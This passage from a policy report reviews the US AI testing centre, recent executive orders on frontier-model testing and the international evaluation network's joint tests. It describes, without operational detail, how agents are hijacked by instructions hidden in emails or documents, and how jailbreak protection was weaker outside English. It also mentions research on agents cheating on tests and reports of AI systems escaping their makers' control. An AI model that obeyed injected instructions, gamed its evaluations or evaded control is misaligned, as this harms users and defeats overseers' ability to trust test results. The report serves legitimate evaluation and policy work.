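The most informative of the later reports is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. By these comparisons, Z.ai was about six months behind the American companies overall and four months behind in hacking.

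GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but NIST warned that this offers limited protection because people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards. Testing before release matters more for open models, since developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

CAISI also worked on testing methods, especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that it reads. To study this, the staff built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a system that generates attacks and refines the most effective ones, to measure how much effort it takes to break a model. They found that ordinary security tests often overestimate how well models resist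 attackers who adapt. They also studied how agents cheat on tests, because cheating would make any certificate based on those tests unreliable.

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes this to The Wall Street Journal, which cited several people familiar with the matter. According to AP, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

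The centre still publishes some research, so AP's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, five weeks after Hsiao's article. NIST's list of the centre's published work also includes an evaluation of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a joint exercise with the British institute. Under its newest name, the centre has issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing. It is also asking for comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

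The halt may therefore have applied mainly to American models. There are reasonable arguments for keeping some results secret, since a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals choose their tools. But the 2024 report on Claude showed that testers can disclose weak safeguards without publishing detailed instructions for getting past them. If the government publishes only its reports on Chinese models, Americans will learn more from it about the weaknesses of foreign AI than about those of the products most of them use.

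### No permission needed

On 2 June 2026, about a week before the reports of the halt, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Stanciuc calls "slimmed-down". The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary framework.

The classified test measures how good a model is at hacking. If the model is good enough, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects secret government systems, can designate it a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The framework is meant to let hospitals, banks and other essential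 services repair their systems before attackers get the same tools.

The order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to design the system. They had to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order gave CAISI no role by name. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

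The order also does not allow the government to stop a release. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on releases authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The officials who run the tests can still warn a company, and perhaps embarrass it.

The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

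National security is a weak excuse for withholding the whole framework. Trump's order sensibly classified the benchmarking process, because developers could train a model to do well on questions they had seen, but it did not require the framework's general rules to be kept secret. Without seeing those rules, outsiders can't tell what a company promises when it takes part, or what officials do if they find something alarming.

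Trump added another voluntary measure in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. He asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

No federal law makes a model's release depend on a safety finding, so Raimondo's certification rule has no more legal force than it had in 2024. Dario Amodei called for such a law in June 2026. He wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. He considered the existing transparency laws, such as California's from 2025, inadequate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said his proposals went "far beyond" anything Washington was seriously considering.

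The government may get to decide which partners can use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It would do so under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to a CNBC report cited by Quartz. Under the June order, companies and officials choose the partners together. But a power to choose a model's early users doesn't oblige anyone to show that the model is safe, and officials could use it to reward friends as well as to keep out criminals.

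### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office refused to hand over the framework documents. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions on AI. Six months earlier, around the time Burns arrived and left, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

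On 8 November, AP reported a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be an earlier or weaker version of the same plan. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

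Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

The centre was never fully independent, though AP calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. It has always answered to a Commerce Secretary whom the president appoints, and Raimondo was a politician with a policy to promote. But it was part of NIST, a laboratory whose reputation depends on accurate measurement. If its leaders answer to the president's advisers, there are fewer people between a test result and someone with a political reason to dislike it. The halt to reports makes this worse, because outsiders cannot tell that a finding was changed if they never see the original.

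Others told AP that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. There are fairly good reasons to expect more prominence. The June order gave the main decisions to the NSA and other security officials, so a testing centre deep inside the Commerce Department could easily do excellent work that no powerful official reads. Kratsios and Cairncross both had to be consulted on the framework, and testers who report to them have a better chance of being heard. More money is still only a hope, as AP reported the same $10 million allocation.

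Congress could protect the centre's independence without cutting it off from the White House, for example by writing its duties into law and requiring it to publish its results. Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the 2024 House bill, has called for making the centre a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk.

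## What became of the Network and the pledges made at the meeting

The US AISI had also made promises to other governments. In its fact sheet for the San Francisco meeting, NIST announced a mission statement for the Network with the American institute as its first chair, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, the findings of a first joint test, and a statement on how to assess risks. It also announced the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of US agencies that would test AI for dangers to national security. The test and the two statements were finished by the time of the meeting. The money, the chairmanship and the taskforce depended on what happened afterward, and Raimondo had two months left in office.

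### A new coordinator and a new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes chose four areas of work in its mission statement. Members would research the risks and abilities of advanced AI and share their most relevant findings. They would work towards common best practices for testing, which might include joint tests. They would look for shared approaches to problems such as interpreting test results. They would also give countries at every level of development access to information and technical tools.

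The United States was to chair this work leading up to the Paris summit of February 2025. Days before the summit opened, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited three unnamed sources who said that no technical staff from the US AISI would attend. Vance led the delegation, which was to include officials from the White House science office. The Network released its second joint test in Paris that week, apparently without the US AISI's technical staff present.

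Members met again in December 2025 in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at that meeting, with the UK as its coordinator. The British called this a "re-focus" on long-term priorities. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The American and British institutes, the Network's two most prominent members, had already dropped "safety" from their own names (Britain's became the AI Security Institute).

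The British still justified the work much as Raimondo had. They said public trust was vital to adoption, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wanted to make trust "the foundation of progress".

The British announcement does not mention the American chairmanship, so it is unclear when that ended or how a coordinator differs from a chair. NIST had called the US the "inaugural" chair in 2024, which suggested that other members could have a turn, so a handover after a year does not necessarily indicate a disagreement. UK AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* refers to the UK's role as coordinator "in 2026", which may mean that the role rotates.

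The United States still takes part, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the United States is staying because it wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also promises continued advocacy for US interests. This language is blunter than anything in the 2024 fact sheet, though Raimondo's department also had national interests in mind and hoped the Network would prevent a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation.

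The Network's most recent known meeting was in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the United States as a member but does not record which members attended.

### The $11 million

The money was for a joint research agenda on synthetic content. The Network wanted scientists to test how well existing methods of showing the origin of digital content withstand attack, look for better methods, and develop safeguards that stop models from producing harmful material such as sexual images of children. NIST listed the six funders' pledges in the fact sheet.

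| Funder | Pledge in US$ million | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| USAID, the US foreign aid agency | 3.80 | For the current fiscal year |
| CSIRO, Australia's science agency | 1.42 | Each year |
| South Korea | 1.80 | Each year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | 3.00 | For scholarship that fits the agenda |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropists | 1.00 | For work on safeguards |
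| Omidyar Network | 0.25 | For 2025 |
| **Total, counting one year of each** | **11.27** | |

Counting all four years of Korea's funding would bring the total to about $16.7 million, so the headline figure was too low in that respect. But it also overstated the money for research on synthetic content, because that was only one use of USAID's $3.8 million, which was for building up, researching and deploying safe AI in the countries where the agency worked. Without USAID's money, the headline figure falls to about $7.5 million.

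USAID's pledge was also the most at risk. The Trump administration dismantled the agency in 2025, during the fiscal year when it was supposed to provide the money. Some of the money may have been paid out before then, or another department may have taken over the projects. This report does not trace what later happened to any of the six pledges, so it does not show that USAID or anyone else broke a promise.

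The US AISI released the final version of its first guidance on synthetic content alongside the fact sheet. The guidance sets out voluntary measures against fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse material. The Network seems to have shifted its focus since then. UK AISI's two accounts of the Network's work in 2026 are about evaluating models, and neither mentions synthetic content.

### Three joint tests

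For the first joint test, American, British and Singaporean staff examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public tests: primary-school maths problems, reading questions that sometimes have no answer in the text (to see whether the model would make one up), and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The members knew the maths and reading tests were probably too easy for leading models, but they wanted to find out whether three governments could run the same test and get the same result.

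At first the two teams' results did not match. Singapore's team scored the model at 89.9% on the maths problems and the American team scored it at 96.4%, although both had given it the same eight worked examples. The teams swapped code and logs and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's output in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

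The reading test results were harder to reconcile because nobody had made a mistake. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. Both approaches are legitimate, since one measures what a model can do with expert help and the other what it does for an ordinary user. But the difference makes Raimondo's certification rule harder to apply than it sounds, because with a pass mark of 80 the same model would have passed the American test and failed the other two.

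Only the American team ran the language test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the team had written its worked examples in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help next time.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, in which the Network's members translated some 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions.

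The exercise also tested how well another language model could grade the answers, with human speakers checking its grades. The model and the human reviewers disagreed most noticeably in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any model was unsafe or fit for release, which shows that the Network was still far from certifying models. The warning was sensible because most of the results came from a single run and some languages had few human reviewers.

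The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for fraud and leaks of private information, led by Singapore, and for hacking, led by the UK. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user's request was innocent, but an attacker tried to hijack the agent and, for example, make it send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained traps without an attacker, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. An agent failed if it carried out a harmful task or refused an innocent one outright, so it could not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

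The testers simulated the agents' tools, so no real money or data could move, which made the tests safer but less realistic. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, a modest but concrete result of the promise of inclusion.

The American role in these exercises shrank. The US helped lead the pilot. For the second exercise, the Network credits the US only with input and analysis on the hacking tests, which the British ran on Mistral Large using two sets of tasks. Seah and colleagues do not list the US among the participants in the third exercise, and neither does the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), which dates that exercise to 17 July 2025. Lutnick had given the American institute a new name and new duties six weeks earlier. That may be part of the reason, but neither source gives one.

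### Guidance for outside testers

The Network finished its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around the time of the Seoul meeting. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), is for third-party evaluators, which are organizations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers only tests that software can grade and that someone else has already written.

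Much of the advice is about choosing the right test. Evaluators should first define exactly what they want to measure, then check that the test measures it, that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model has not already seen the answers in training. If a language model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

The members also settled the question that the reading test raised in 2024. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but they may vary the prompts between models to find out the best each can do. If they do, they should record every change and its effect on the results.

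The members based the document mainly on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US center CAISI, and cite it repeatedly. The US was missing from the list of testers in 2025, but it supplied much of the method a year later.

The guidance does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, or studies of uplift. The US and British institutes could not have relied on it for the most important parts of their 2024 report on Claude. It also omits the interpretation of results, which the mission statement had listed as an example of the shared approaches members would seek. The members may cover some of these subjects later, and they plan to turn to agents next.

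After San Diego, UK AISI reported that the Network's members had also agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and should make their main findings clear to non-specialists. Members had not settled how much to disclose about dangerous abilities. Canada's institute later proposed publishing as much as possible while withholding details such as test questions on biological weapons. The reported halt to CAISI's reports went much further, and the Network's principles could not prevent it because they are not binding.

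### Six qualities of a risk assessment

The fourth item was a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office coordinated the statement with the UK. The members agreed that an assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria describe how to assess a risk but don't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also raised the possibility of its members carrying out risk assessments together. This report does not establish whether they have done so.

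The members' later discussions suggest that progress was slow. After San Diego, they still had not decided whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the thing a test measures could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations are not about risk. That is true of a maths test, but evaluators who want to assess risk have to explain why a high score is a cause for concern.

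The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' model evaluations to be reproducible, according to the Network's 2026 guidance. The requirement alone doesn't show that the Network influenced the code, because reproducibility is a basic standard in any science.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The taskforce was entirely American, and the US AISI chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop new tests, assess risks together and try to break models' safeguards in fields including nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional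 weapons.

The plan made up for the institute's small staff, which could not include experts on all of these subjects. The Energy Department's laboratories had such experts, and some of them expected to work on models before release. Jessica Baweja, a psychologist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, said the taskforce could help determine what risks a model might pose to the public and whether people could use it for harmful activities (PNNL (2024)).

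The taskforce survived the change of government and grew. In May 2026 NIST added a note to its original announcement saying that TRAINS now included participants from more than ten agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published the same month, experts from across the government regularly give feedback through the taskforce and may take part in the tests. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the model could do when it did not refuse. The new agreements also allowed for testing in classified settings.

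TRAINS was probably the easiest item on the list for the new administration to keep, because it already covered the risks that Lutnick had told the centre to focus on. NIST has not said which agencies joined later, how many of the 40 evaluations involved the taskforce, or whether its advice ever led a company to change a model.
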